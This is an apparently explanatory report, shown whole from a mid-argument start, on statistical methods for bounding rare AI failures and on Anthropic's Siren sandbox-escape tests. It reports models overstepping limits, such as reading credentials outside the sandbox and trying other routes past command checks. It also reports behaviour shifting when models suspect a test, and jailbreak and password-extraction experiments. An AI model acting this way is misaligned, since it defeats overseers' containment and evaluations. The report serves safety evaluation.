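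The calculation starts with the success rates that remain plausible after forty failures. If the rate were 8.8% at every milestone, all forty runs would fail with probability (1 − 0.088)^40, or about 2.5%, which is the cut-off at this confidence level. Unequal rates can also fit the record, but equal rates give the largest product, so the chance of passing all four milestones in a row is at most 0.088^4, or about 1 in 16,600. This is lower than DeepMind's 1 in 2,700 partly because the two bounds mean different things. The procedure used here limits how often its bound can be wrong, whatever the true success rates are, whereas DeepMind's bound is what one should believe given a particular starting assumption.

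Under full reset, a streak of four successes can end at any of B − 3 places in B attempts. Multiplying B − 3 by the 1 in 16,600 chance of a streak ending at a given place shows that the risk stays below 1% as long as B is no more than 169.

This bound is slightly too cautious because it counts streaks starting at points where none could start. An agent that passes the first milestone and fails the second has used two attempts, and no new streak can begin between them. To correct this, Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues used a computer to divide the plausible success rates into about 1.28 million regions and bound the exact risk in each. This extends the limit to 185 attempts. At 186, equal success rates already give a risk just above 1%, so 185 is the most the same rule allows.

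Under full retention, the forty failures support a risk below 1% for only ten attempts. The agent needs four successes in this case, and they don't have to be consecutive. At a success rate of 8.8%, its chance of getting them is 0.8% in ten attempts and more than 1% in eleven. In forty attempts, as many as the test contained, the chance could be as high as 47%. Under full reset, the risk over forty attempts is at most about 0.2%.

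These numbers count milestone attempts. A complete trial under full reset starts at the first milestone and runs until the agent fails or finishes, so it can use one to four attempts. Counted in complete trials, the limit is 166. This is close to 169 and 185 because an agent with a low success rate usually fails at the first milestone, so the average trial uses only about 1.1 attempts. If the early milestones were easy, trials would use more attempts and the two counts would differ more. A developer who reads "169 attempts" as 169 user sessions, each with many tries at many steps, would badly overestimate what the test supports.

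The next table, from their sensitivity analysis, shows how changes in the test affect the limits. Every row assumes that all runs failed and uses 97.5% confidence. The full-reset column gives the simpler analytic limit.

| Test record and risk limit | Attempts covered, full reset | Attempts covered, full retention |
|---|---|---|
| 4 milestones, 10 runs each, 1% risk | 169 | 10 |
| 4 milestones, 5 runs each, 1% risk | 15 | 6 |
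| 4 milestones, 20 runs each, 1% risk | 2,427 | 19 |
| 4 milestones, 40 runs each, 1% risk | 37,061 | 37 |
| 6 milestones, 10 runs each, 1% risk | 222,455 | 31 |
| 4 milestones, 10 runs each, 0.1% risk | 19 | 6 |

Doubling the runs at each milestone from 10 to 20 multiplies the full-reset limit by 14 but only about doubles the full-retention limit. With four milestones, the number of attempts covered grows with roughly the fourth power of the number of runs under full reset, and in proportion to the number of runs under full retention.

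The difference becomes extreme in a large deployment. To show that the risk is below 0.01% over a million attempts at four milestones, a tester needs about 1,200 failed runs under full reset and about 16 million under full retention. Testing only complete trials would take tens of billions. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues also prove that, for rare risks, no test with the same error rate needs substantially fewer failed runs than their method. If a system saves progress, changing what survives a failure would therefore help far more than allocating the runs differently.

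An ordinary evaluation can include 1,200 runs, which makes the method attractive for rare harms that direct testing cannot cover. The method needs fewer runs because it multiplies small numbers together, so its estimates are only as reliable as the assumptions that permit the multiplication.

### When the multiplication does not hold

The multiplication relies on the untested transport assumption that success rates are no higher in deployment than in the test. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues need this cap to hold at every milestone, whatever has happened before. The agent may remember, change its approach or take advice from a user, as long as none of this raises its chance of success above the cap.

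An average rate below the cap is not enough. Suppose an agent finds a useful script in its environment in 1% of deployments, and passes all four milestones if it finds the script but none otherwise. If test runs find the script equally often, the success rate at each milestone is 1%, and the product of the four rates is 1 in 100 million. The true chance of completing the task is 1%, because the same script gets the agent through all four milestones. There is about a two-thirds chance that the agent would not find the script in any of forty separate test runs.

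If milestones can depend on one another in any way, forty failures at separate milestones provide no more evidence than forty failed runs of the complete task, and the upper limit on a complete trial returns to about 9%. The reduction from 9% to 1 in 16,600 comes entirely from the assumption about deployment, not from additional data.

Starting an agent from a prepared state can also give misleading results. The agent has to work out what the finished code does, whereas it might already know how to extend code it had written itself. Tidy code written by an expert may also make the next step easier than it would be in use. Højmark and colleagues met this problem in a task that required GPT-3.5 to modify a small program, run it and modify it again. Only seven of 100 runs passed the first milestone, and they left poor-quality code behind. Starting the second milestone from that code gave an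 estimate of 0.1% for the whole task, while starting from a human-written solution gave 4.3%. In 100 complete runs, the agent passed both milestones in order once. One success is too few to show which estimate is closer, but the choice of starting state changed the estimate by a factor of 43.

DeepMind's tests used human-written solutions as starting points. An agent that has never passed a milestone leaves no states of its own to start from, so human-written solutions are the only option.

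Newer models may also notice something odd about a prepared state. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether 14 models could detect that someone had replaced one of their earlier turns in a conversation. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, scoring 0.80 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When the models only had to continue the conversation, they almost never mentioned the change, and only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ever did. The experiment used ordinary conversations, so it does not show that a model which detects a prepared state performs differently on a milestone. Testers still have reason to check, especially if the model might try less hard when it suspects a test.

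The multiplication also assumes that the agent must pass every milestone in order, so the product omits successes in which the agent skips a milestone or reaches the goal in a way the tester did not foresee. During the development of SandboxEscapeBench, models found four unplanned routes to the flag. A staged test built around the intended weakness would have missed all four.

Højmark and colleagues measured the effect on ten tasks, most of them exercises in programming, mathematics or logic. They ran GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 100 times on each complete task and 100 times at each milestone, then scored the complete runs in two ways. When a run had to pass every milestone to count as a success, the measured success rate fell within the milestone method's 97.5% interval on nine of the ten tasks. When only the final answer mattered, the measured rate was above the interval on seven of the ten. The table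 shows four of the tasks scored the second way.

| Task | Milestone estimate | Upper limit of the estimate | Measured success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modify a program, run it, modify it again | 0.1% | 0.3% | 3% |
| Follow puzzles through a series of folders | 39% | 48% | 79% |
| Calculate quantities of freon | 56% | 65% | 91% |
| Submit a number and keep doubling it | 95% | 97% | 96% |

The estimate is accurate on the doubling task, which leaves almost no room for alternative routes. On the folder task, the agent succeeded about twice as often as the milestone-based estimate. Højmark and colleagues chose tasks with a strict sequence, which should have favoured the method, and they expect larger errors on open-ended work. For example, someone debugging a large program can often fix the faults in several orders, but a fixed list of milestones allows for only one.

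The program-modification task is the most relevant to a safety bound because it is the only one with a low success rate. Its measured rate, three successes in 100 runs, was ten times the upper limit of 0.3%. Chance is an unlikely explanation, since a true rate of 0.3% would produce three or more successes less than 1% of the time. If DeepMind's bound for "Implement paper" were too low by the same factor, the corrected bound would be 1 in 270 instead of 1 in 2,700. One small task is too little to justify such a correction, but it does show that a bound can understate the risk by a factor of ten.

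DeepMind's fallback for milestones that the agent never passed, called expert best-of-N, is less reliable still. The model proposes several next actions, and a human expert picks one that makes progress. The proposals are ranked from most to least likely, and choosing the one at rank i multiplies the estimated chance of success by 1/(i(i + 1)). Choosing even the top-ranked proposal therefore halves the estimate, however easy the step, and eight trivial steps reduce it to 1 in 256, or 0.4%. The method's estimate for the doubling task was also 0.4%, although the agent completed that task 96% of the time. Højmark and colleagues found almost no relation between these estimates and the measured success rates, and judged the method unsuitable for safety decisions.

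They recommend borrowing from the study of rare events in engineering and physics instead. One established technique, subset simulation, also multiplies conditional probabilities, but it does not need a tester to specify the steps. It scores each sample by its closeness to the event, keeps those that pass a threshold, generates variations of them, and repeats with a higher threshold. If a tenth of the samples pass each threshold, six rounds reach events with a probability of one in a million. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) applies the technique to rare responses by varying the prompts, and *SCARCE* (2026) applies it to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safety training.

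Both depend on a score that rises before the event occurs. For harmful text, a tester can grade the severity of each response. An escape test that records only whether the agent got out has no such score, and a score based on partial progress would again raise the question of which escape routes it covers.

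## Anthropic's forecasting method: estimating behaviour too rare to appear in a test

For text, the probability of a harmful answer provides a graded score even when every answer in a test is harmless. A language model picks each token at random according to a set of probabilities, so the same prompt can produce 999 refusals and one harmful answer. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use the probability of the harmful answer as an early warning in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, work done mostly at Anthropic. They measure it for every query in a small test, see how fast the highest values rise as the number of queries grows, and extend the trend to the number of queries in a deployment.

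### Why a few queries can carry most of the risk

The elicitation probability of a query is the chance that one output sampled for it shows the unwanted behaviour. If a deployment receives n queries with elicitation probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, and the model answers each one once, the probability of at least one bad output is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) ⋯ (1 − pₙ).

This is 1 − (1 − p)^n with a separate rate for each query. Jones and colleagues call it the aggregate risk.

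Suppose a deployment receives 100,000 queries. Ten of them each have a 10% chance of producing a harmful answer, and the other 99,990 each have a chance of about one in a billion. The average chance per query is about one in 100,000, yet the chance of at least one harmful answer is 65%. Nearly all of that risk comes from the ten bad queries, since the others together add about one in 10,000. A user who came across one of the ten and sent it 50 times would have a 99.5% chance of getting at least one harmful answer.

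A developer who tried 1,000 of these queries once each would see no harmful answer about 99% of the time. Sampling each query thousands of times would not help much, because there is a 90% chance that none of the ten worst queries is among the 1,000. The developer has to estimate the elicitation probabilities of the worst queries in deployment from those of milder queries in the test. That can work if the probabilities rise gradually from the ordinary queries to the worst ones, but not if they jump from one in a billion to 10%, as they do here.

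### Extrapolating from the ten worst queries

The developer starts by drawing test queries from the same source as the deployment's queries and estimating each one's elicitation probability. It can do this directly by sampling many outputs per query and counting the bad ones. If the unwanted output is one fixed sentence, the developer can instead compute the probability from the model's token probabilities in a single pass, without sampling.

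The method forecasts Q(n), the level of elicitation probability reached or exceeded by one query in n. A deployment of n queries contains one such query on average, so Jones and colleagues use Q(n) as their forecast for the worst query. In a large deployment, the worst query exceeds Q(n) about 63% of the time, so Q(n) is not an upper limit.

They then convert each elicitation probability p into a score,

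ψ = −log(−log p),

which increases with p. Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. The central assumption is that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of this share falls along a straight line:

log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b, with a negative.

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. Setting the share to 1/n gives the forecast score for a deployment of n queries,

ψ(n) = −(log n + b) / a,

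and Q(n) is then e^(−e^(−ψ(n))).

The double logarithm means that when each probability is written as a power of ten, every tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies the exponent by the same factor. If one query in 100 reaches a probability of one in a million (10^−6) and one in 1,000 reaches one in 10,000 (10^−4), the factor is two-thirds, and the forecasts continue as follows.

| Number of queries | Exponent | Forecast for the worst query |
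|---|---|---|
| 100 | −6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | −4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | −2.67 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | −1.78 | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 | −1.19 | 1 in 15 |

A test of 1,000 such queries with one answer each would almost certainly show no instance of the behaviour. To forecast the aggregate risk, Jones and colleagues draw n elicitation probabilities at random and put them into the product above. They take the ordinary probabilities from the test and the rarest from the fitted line.

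The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in a sample. For many distributions, these values approach one of three forms as the sample grows, and the line is straight for one of them, the Gumbel. The argument for expecting the Gumbel form here is an analogy with how a model's prediction error falls as its training grows, which is a reason to try the line but doesn't prove that it fits.

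### How accurate the forecasts were

Most of the tests concerned misuse. For each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual training to refuse wrote 100,000 queries meant to draw out instructions. The models under test included Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku. To keep costs down, the researchers mostly measured the probability that a model would produce one fixed sentence containing the dangerous information, or one keyword from that sentence.

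A second group of tests used 100,000 system prompts that gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet the role of an assistant in a field such as sales or medicine. The model then answered questions with two options, one of which meant seeking power, avoiding shutdown, or exfiltrating its own weights or other important information.

The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of ten. The baseline fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten.

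| Forecast | Error | Baseline error |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse: probability for the worst query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Misuse: share of queries above a set probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Misuse: chance of at least one match in the deployment | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Unwanted choices: probability for the worst system prompt | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Unwanted choices: share of system prompts that tip the model into the choice | 1.05 | 4.1 |

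An average error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of 50, which is large for a safety decision. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of the worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. Even these misses were small in absolute terms, averaging under 0.02, because the fixed sentences were so unlikely. With 900 test queries and a deployment of 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten. Forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline.

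Averaging the share-of-queries forecasts over many different test sets halved their error, so much of the error comes from which queries happen to be in the test set. A developer with only one test set cannot remove that part of the error by averaging.

The longest extrapolation for the worst query went from 100 queries to 90,000, a factor of 900. The aggregate forecasts reached 500,000 queries, but only by drawing repeatedly from the same 100,000. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary for general readers, describes calculating risks for millions of queries from a few thousand, but none of the tests checked a forecast at that scale.

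A smaller experiment measured something closer to what a deployer wants to know. For each of 10,000 queries to Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled 100 outputs and counted every one that contained the keyword, whatever its wording. If fewer than ten queries for a substance produced a hit, they sampled 500 outputs per query. The worst-query forecasts were off by 0.17 powers of ten, a factor of about 1.5. When no test query had more than a 50% chance of producing the keyword but one in deployment did, the forecast was correctly above 50% three-quarters of the time. The errors were small partly because of the cases chosen, since a probability that shows up in 100 or 500 samples is already fairly high and a forecast of it has less room to be wrong by powers of ten.

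The questions about moving weights out are the closest of these tests to escape. Across all the two-option questions, the forecast for the worst system prompt was off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. The forecast's advantage was smaller in the cases where forecasting matters most, those with no system prompt above 50% in the test, where the errors were 0.14 and 0.18. Jones and colleagues caution that a multiple-choice answer might not match what the model does when given a more open-ended prompt.

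### When the forecast comes out too high or too low

The forecasts for misuse were too high about two-thirds of the time. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, trace part of this to the fitting procedure. The method treats the highest of 44 scores as if it were exactly at the one-in-45 level, though in any given test it may be much more or much less extreme. Anthropic's researchers also fit the line with the scores on the horizontal axis and then use it to predict scores, which makes the predictions climb too steeply. With 44 test prompts and ten points in the fit, the average forecast for a deployment of 891 prompts matches what about 2,400 prompts would produce, even when the scores follow the assumed straight line perfectly.

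Schwarzer and Niekum advise against treating an error on the cautious side as a safety margin, because the size of the error depends on the number of points in the fit, the length of the extrapolation and the shape of the tail. A developer who wants a margin can add one to an accurate forecast.

The forecast is instead too low when the deployment contains a rare group of high-risk queries that the test missed. In the example with ten bad queries among 100,000, nine out of ten tests of 1,000 queries would contain only ordinary ones. A line fitted to their scores, all near one in a billion, would give a forecast far below 10%. Fitting more points or using a more flexible curve would not correct the forecast, because the test scores contain no information about the missing group.

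Schwarzer and Niekum built this situation on purpose. They gave Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, a secret password and sent it prompts designed to extract the password. Only 0.32% of the prompts had been optimized by computer against that model. About 87% of tests with 44 prompts contain none of these, while a deployment of 891 prompts nearly always contains at least one, so the forecasts were too low, as intended.

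The forecasts were also too low on real user prompts. The researchers took prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and forecast the worst-case probability that a reply would open with a word from a blocklist. The forecast was below the true value for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. An offensive first word is a mild failure, and the prompts come from a single collection, but they resemble real use more closely than the generated queries or the password game do. The supposedly usual bias towards caution did not appear, so developers should not count on it.

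Both papers mostly assume that test and deployment queries come from the same source. When Schwarzer and Niekum drew the password tests only from the mildest kind of prompt and the deployment queries from the other kinds, the squared error of the forecast rose about 4.5-fold. They also prove that two populations of queries can be almost identical by standard statistical measures and still differ by any amount in the rare cases that determine the forecast. Attackers adapt their queries to the model, so the population is likely to change in those rare cases. There is also evidence that models can deliberately take an unwanted action too rarely for a small test to show it.

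Their proposed remedy is to train the model so that its worst cases are easier to forecast. In the password game, this cut the squared forecast error about 60-fold and lowered the highest probability of a leak by about 40 orders of magnitude. The training needs a safeguard. In a version without one, it made the forecast more accurate by making the model worse, raising the highest probability of a leak from about 11% to over 50%. The largest model they trained had eight billion parameters, so nobody knows yet whether the remedy works on frontier systems.

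### Estimating rare outputs with fewer samples

All of this requires decent estimates of small probabilities, and getting them by sampling takes many samples. A prompt with a true failure rate of one in 10,000 has a 99% chance of showing no failures in 100 samples. Stress tests like Broadwater's multiply the observed failure rate by the expected number of queries. For that prompt the observed rate would usually be zero, so the forecast would be no incidents.

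Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, show how common such prompts are. They gave five small open models 313 harmful requests with no jailbreak. When each model gave only its most likely answer, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. Over 10,000 random samples per request, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests and Qwen to 64%. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 18%.

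The judge that labels the answers becomes a serious source of error at this scale. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, a perfectly safe model would appear to give at least one harmful answer to 63% of requests when each request is sampled 10,000 times. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that automated judges make mistakes. Anyone who uses one to measure a rate of one in 10,000 needs to know that its false-alarm rate is much lower than that.

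Their method for cutting the cost is importance sampling, an old technique for rare events. They make an unsafe version of the model by adding a fixed pattern to its internal activations, which makes it less likely to refuse, and sample answers from this version. Each harmful answer then counts with the weight

(probability of the answer under the original model) / (probability of the answer under the unsafe version).

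The average of these weights over all samples, with harmless answers counting as zero, estimates how often the original model gives harmful answers. Suppose the unsafe version gives one particular harmful answer in 20% of samples, and the original gives it once in 10,000. Each occurrence has a weight of 0.0001/0.2, or 0.0005. In 500 samples from the unsafe version, the answer will appear about 100 times, for a total weight of 0.05. Dividing by 500 gives one in 10,000, the original model's rate. Sampling the original model 500 times would produce no harmful answer 95% of the time.

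In tests on harmful requests, flattery and invented facts, this approach matched direct estimates from 10,000 samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The tester needs the model's weights, which outside evaluators of commercial models usually lack. The unsafe version must also fail in the same ways as the original. If the original sometimes causes a kind of harm that the unsafe version almost never causes, a sample of ordinary size will miss it and the estimate will be too low.

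Because these estimates take less compute, Angell and colleagues could also measure how much wording matters. They had another model paraphrase each request 25 times without trying to make it more likely to get a harmful answer. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the chance of a harmful answer from the model Phi-4 rose from about one in a million with the original wording to 19% with the worst paraphrase. A low rate for one wording is therefore poor evidence that the rate will be low when the same request is worded differently.

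They then used the estimates from 30% of the paraphrases to predict the worst case among the other 70%, which stood in for deployment, and the predictions were close. This was an easy test because the deployment set was little more than twice the size of the test set, and the random split put paraphrases of the same request in both.

### From single answers to agent runs

In an escape evaluation, a starting situation takes the place of a query, and a complete run takes the place of an output. The situation consists of a task, a set of tools and a sandbox with whatever openings it has. Following Jones and colleagues, a tester might take 1,000 situations and sample 100 runs of each, for a total of 100,000 runs. Many early SandboxEscapeBench tests cost roughly one dollar per run, and at that price the full set would cost about $100,000. At the benchmark's later budget of 100 million tokens per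 run, it could use ten trillion tokens.

Even if the tester can afford 100 runs per situation, that would not be enough for a well-contained agent. The fit needs ten situations with estimated escape probabilities above zero. If even the worst ten have rates of only one in 10,000, each has about a 1% chance of producing an escape in 100 runs, so almost all of the ten highest estimates will be zero. Jones and colleagues suggest saving money by sampling less from situations that are unlikely to reach the top ten. That helps once some situations have produced more escapes than others, but not while every count is zero.

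A tester can't calculate the chance of an escape directly from the model's token probabilities, as they could for a fixed sentence. A model could escape through many different sequences of commands, so the probability of any one sequence would greatly understate the total chance of an escape. Each sequence also depends on how the computer responds.

In theory, importance sampling also works for long runs. Angell and colleagues give the formula for conversations with several turns, but they tested only single answers from models that do not reason at length first. The weight of a run is the product of the weights of its turns, so small mismatches compound. Suppose that at each step the ratio of the original model's probability to the unsafe version's is equally likely to be 0.8 or 1.2, independently of the other steps. After 200 steps, a few runs have very large weights and most have weights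 near zero. By the usual rule for effective sample size, about 2,500 weighted runs would then give as much information as one ordinary run.

The closest thing to a test on agents is a second experiment by Schwarzer and Niekum, in which a simple program learned to cross a small grid while avoiding traps. They forecast how badly it would do on the worst layout. Training for predictability improved the forecasts even when they scored each layout using between one and sixteen sampled runs. But runs on a grid take almost no compute, and the score was graded, so every run gave some information about how close the program came to failing.

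A tester could partly solve this problem by measuring single decisions instead of whole runs. For example, the tester can stop a run when the agent has just found a usable password, then sample the next action thousands of times, or read its probability directly if the agent is choosing between fixed options. This makes the methods for single answers usable again, but the tester must choose the decision points in advance. The resulting forecast estimates how often the agent would start to misuse the password, not how often it would escape.

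## Siren: does a model use an opening it finds?

An agent that finds a usable password still has to choose whether to use it. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) tested whether Anthropic's Claude models use such openings. Siren gives a model a routine task in a deliberately weakened sandbox and places something outside the sandbox that would help the model finish. Anthropic had already seen Claude models "helpfully" escape a sandbox when nobody had asked them to.

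Unlike SandboxEscapeBench, Siren doesn't tell the model to escape, and its openings are easy to find, so the results mostly reflect propensity rather than capability. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether models would use dangerous tools if they had them, found that propensity is largely unrelated to capability and depends heavily on circumstances. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini had rates of 2.2% and 7.8% under standard conditions, but under pressure the rates of such seemingly safe models rose to as much as 59.3%.

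### The scenarios and the three outcomes

Siren has 26 sandboxes of five types, from light separation between programs to full virtual machines. Each sandbox contains a configuration error or a publicly known vulnerability. According to Infobae's *Anthropic puso trampas a sus agentes de IA para ver si escapan* (2026), the tasks are ordinary system administration, and some are impossible to finish from inside the sandbox. The bait is an important file, a credential or a service that imitates the internet.

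The prompts also contain tempting text, which may ask for a thorough search, stress the stakes or add urgency. Claude wrote and tested these texts, and AI judges rejected any that were unrealistic or gave permission to leave the sandbox. The combinations make more than 1,700 fixed scenarios, which six Claude models attempted without the safeguards of the released products. A second, hardened sandbox surrounds the weak one, so a model that gets out can't reach any real system.

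O'Rahilly and Kaviani record three outcomes:

- Reaching outside: the model looked at something beyond the boundary or tried to access it.
- Use: the model used the bait.
- Misaligned use: the model used it in a way that no reasonable reading of the scenario allows.

Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe* describes a typical case of misaligned use, in which the agent reads a credential outside the sandbox and runs a command with it, convinced that its task permits this. The agent puts finishing the task ahead of respecting the boundary, which doesn't require any wish to escape.

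The table shows the published rates. Its last column gives the number of such openings needed for a 95% chance of at least one occurrence, calculated from 1 − (1 − p)^n, which assumes the openings are independent.

| Outcome | Model | Share of scenarios | Openings for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching outside | Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5, Mythos 5.2 | 21–32% | 8–13 |
| Misaligned use | Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5, Mythos 5.2 | 0.6–1.6% | 186–498 |
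| Misaligned use | Mythos 5.1 | 12.7% | 23 |
| Misaligned use | Mythos 5 | 25.8% | 11 |

Some press reports mixed up the outcomes. *Anthropic создала ловушку для ИИ-моделей и проверила, будут ли те нарушать запреты* (2026) gives 0.6–1.6% as the rate at which recent models tried to leave the sandbox, and ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026) gives it as the rate at which they fell for the trap. IT之家's *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* says the figure covers only misaligned use. If escape means getting past the boundary for any reason, the closer figure is 21–32%, which is at least 13 times as high but also includes failed attempts.

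The nearest figures for the middle outcome, use of the bait, come from a separate escape test of more than 1,800 scenarios. *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 used outside material in 39% of them, compared with 5.1% for Sonnet 5.5, 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2. The gap between older and newer models therefore also appears in a second set of scenarios.

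Anthropic can't fully explain the improvement. It credits training that discourages crossing boundaries, but this isn't enough to explain the result for Mythos 5.2. That model's use of outside resources fell during reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from trial and reward. If the developer doesn't know why a rate fell, nobody can assume it will stay low in the next model. Anthropic now runs Siren on new models before release.

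### What 1% per opening means for a deployment

Suppose a model misuses what it finds at 1% of tempting openings, which is within the range for the recent models. Over 300 such openings, the chance of at least one misuse is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%, and the expected number of misuses is three.

The 300 refers to openings, not sessions. Siren puts an easy way out and a useful prize in every scenario, so its rates apply only when the model already has both. If only one session in 10,000 offers both, it takes three million sessions to produce 300 openings. A reviewer therefore needs a separate estimate of how often openings occur to apply a Siren rate to a deployment.

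Independence is also doubtful. A 1% rate over 1,700 scenarios is about 17 cases of misuse, and each of the 26 sandboxes accounts for about 65 scenarios on average. All 17 cases could have come from one sandbox, in which case the model would misuse about 26% of openings of that kind and none of the others. A company that runs all its agents in identical containers, and doesn't know which of the 26 kinds they resemble, would then have about a 1 in 26 chance (4%) of any misuse over 300 openings, rather than 95%. If its containers resembled the unsafe kind, it should expect about 78 misuses, so the average across all 26 kinds is still three. A breakdown of misuse by sandbox would show how much this matters.

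### Stated rules, reporting tools and command checks

The wording of the task greatly affected how often models reached outside the sandbox. Faisal reports that removing deadlines and warnings about the consequences of failure changed the rate by at most 6 percentage points. The rate fell by 23 to 26 points in five of the six models when the prompts neither granted wide powers over the machine nor asked for an exhaustive search and an account of everything examined. People often include instructions like these in real prompts, rarely with sandboxes in mind.

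O'Rahilly and Kaviani then added a description of the sandbox and six rules to the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. Among other things, the rules forbid reading the host machine's files outside the workspace, using credentials unrelated to the task and sending data to unapproved destinations. The model must stop and tell someone if it lacks access that the task needs.

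With these rules, the models reached outside 68% to 96% less often. The recent ones still did so in at most about 2% of scenarios, and Mythos 5 in nearly a quarter. At 2%, a model would reach outside about six times in 300 openings instead of 63 to 96, but the chance that it does so at least once is still 99.8%. Such rules therefore help a great deal if the harm grows with each escape, but very little if a single escape is a disaster.

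The Mythos 5 figure also gives a rough idea of how the model behaves without the rules. The rules cut its rate of reaching outside by at least 68%, to nearly a quarter of scenarios, so without them it must have reached outside in about three-quarters or more. Its rate of misaligned use was 25.8%, so it misused something in roughly a quarter to a third of the scenarios in which it reached outside. For the recent models this share is between 2% and 8%. They reach outside less often, and they are also much less likely to do something plainly wrong when they do.

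In another experiment, the models had a tool for reporting sandbox flaws to the people in charge of the sandbox, which lowered the rate of reaching outside it by 7 to 33 percentage points. When models could also see whether another model had already reported the flaw, recent models reached outside in 1.1% to 10% of scenarios, according to Clubic. Stated rules did better on this measure, but it doesn't count the later runs that can't use a flaw because it was reported and fixed. Reporting can therefore reduce the number of openings as well as the chance that a model uses each one.

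The last measure was auto mode, a feature of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code in which a second model checks whether an action fits the user's request before the action runs. Anthropic replayed the recorded cases of misuse, and the check blocked the first command aimed at the bait in 96% to 100% of them. These figures probably overstate how well the check works, because Anthropic had tuned it on the same cases. The test also covered shell commands only, and some of Claude Code's other tools, including its file readers, bypass the check.

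A replay can't show what the agent would have done after it was blocked. Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026) cites Anthropic's documentation for managed agents, which warns that an agent may try another route when it hits an obstacle. If the check had an independent 4% chance of missing each such command, an agent that tried 17 different ones would have a 50% chance of getting at least one through.

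With all three measures in place, misaligned use fell to zero for five models and to 0.1% for Mythos 5. Faisal puts the remaining rate of reaching outside at 0% to 3.7%. The measures also lowered two models' completion rates by about nine percentage points on tasks that were possible without leaving.

The rule of three applies to the results with no misuse. If the 1,700 scenarios were independent draws from the openings a deployment will meet, finding no misuse would still be consistent with a rate of up to about 0.18%. At that rate, the chance of at least one misuse in 300 openings is 41%. If scenarios in the same sandbox tend to have the same result, the evidence is closer to 26 trials without misuse, which is consistent with a rate of up to 11%. The tuning of the command check weakens the evidence further. Anthropic says that none of these measures replaces configuring the sandbox correctly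 and fixing its flaws, and its documentation states that model behaviour is not a security control.

### How the test conditions could bias an estimate

Anthropic cautions that Siren's rates do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use. The test pushes the rates up because its openings are easier to find than most real ones, its prompts contain deliberate temptation, some of its tasks can't be finished honestly, and the tested models lacked the safeguards in the released products. Applying the 1% to every session, or to every flaw in a sandbox, would therefore probably overestimate the risk.

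The rates could also be too low. The scenarios cover 26 sandboxes and a limited set of temptations, and a deployment may contain a combination that tempts the model much more than any of these. The jump to 59.3% in *PropensityBench* shows how far an ordinary test can understate what a model does under pressure, although the tools there were simulated and the models are from 2025. Deadlines had little effect in Siren, so the effect of pressure evidently varies between tests.

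Suspicion of being tested is harder to correct for, because even the direction of its effect is uncertain. The four recent models raised the possibility of a test in their written reasoning in 43% to 67% of scenarios, with Sonnet 5.5 highest, compared with 29% and 36% for the two older models. The researchers can't tell whether the recent models stay inside because they suspect a test or whether both traits come from training.

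If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, Siren understates the risk. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports that in joint work by OpenAI and the evaluation company Apollo Research, models often mentioned the evaluation in their reasoning, and that removing this awareness reliably increased misbehaviour. But O'Rahilly says that in other experiments at Anthropic, Claude sometimes kept to its limits better when it thought the situation was real. In that case Siren overstates the risk.

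A reviewer can at least calculate how large the first effect might be. Suppose a model has Sonnet 5.5's suspicion rate of 67% and a misuse rate of 1%. In the worst case, suspicion prevents all misuse, so all the misuse comes from the 33% of scenarios in which the model suspected nothing, and its misuse rate in those is about 3%. At that rate, the chance of at least one misuse reaches 95% after 99 openings, compared with 299 at a rate of 1%.

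By the same reasoning, the suspicion that models express can't explain the whole improvement from old to new models. Even if suspicion prevented all misuse, a recent model's misuse rate in scenarios where it expressed no suspicion would be at most 1.6%/0.33, or about 5%, compared with at least 18% for Mythos 5.1.

Both calculations fail if models suspect a test without writing it down. In Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5.2, investigators also looked at the model's internal activity, and in 43% of its audit transcripts (separate from Siren) they judged that awareness of a test had influenced a concrete choice. In a post on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company published this figure with little or no estimate of whether the awareness made the behaviour better or worse, or by how much. The objection is fair, because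 a reviewer who knows only how often a model suspects a test doesn't know which way to adjust the result.

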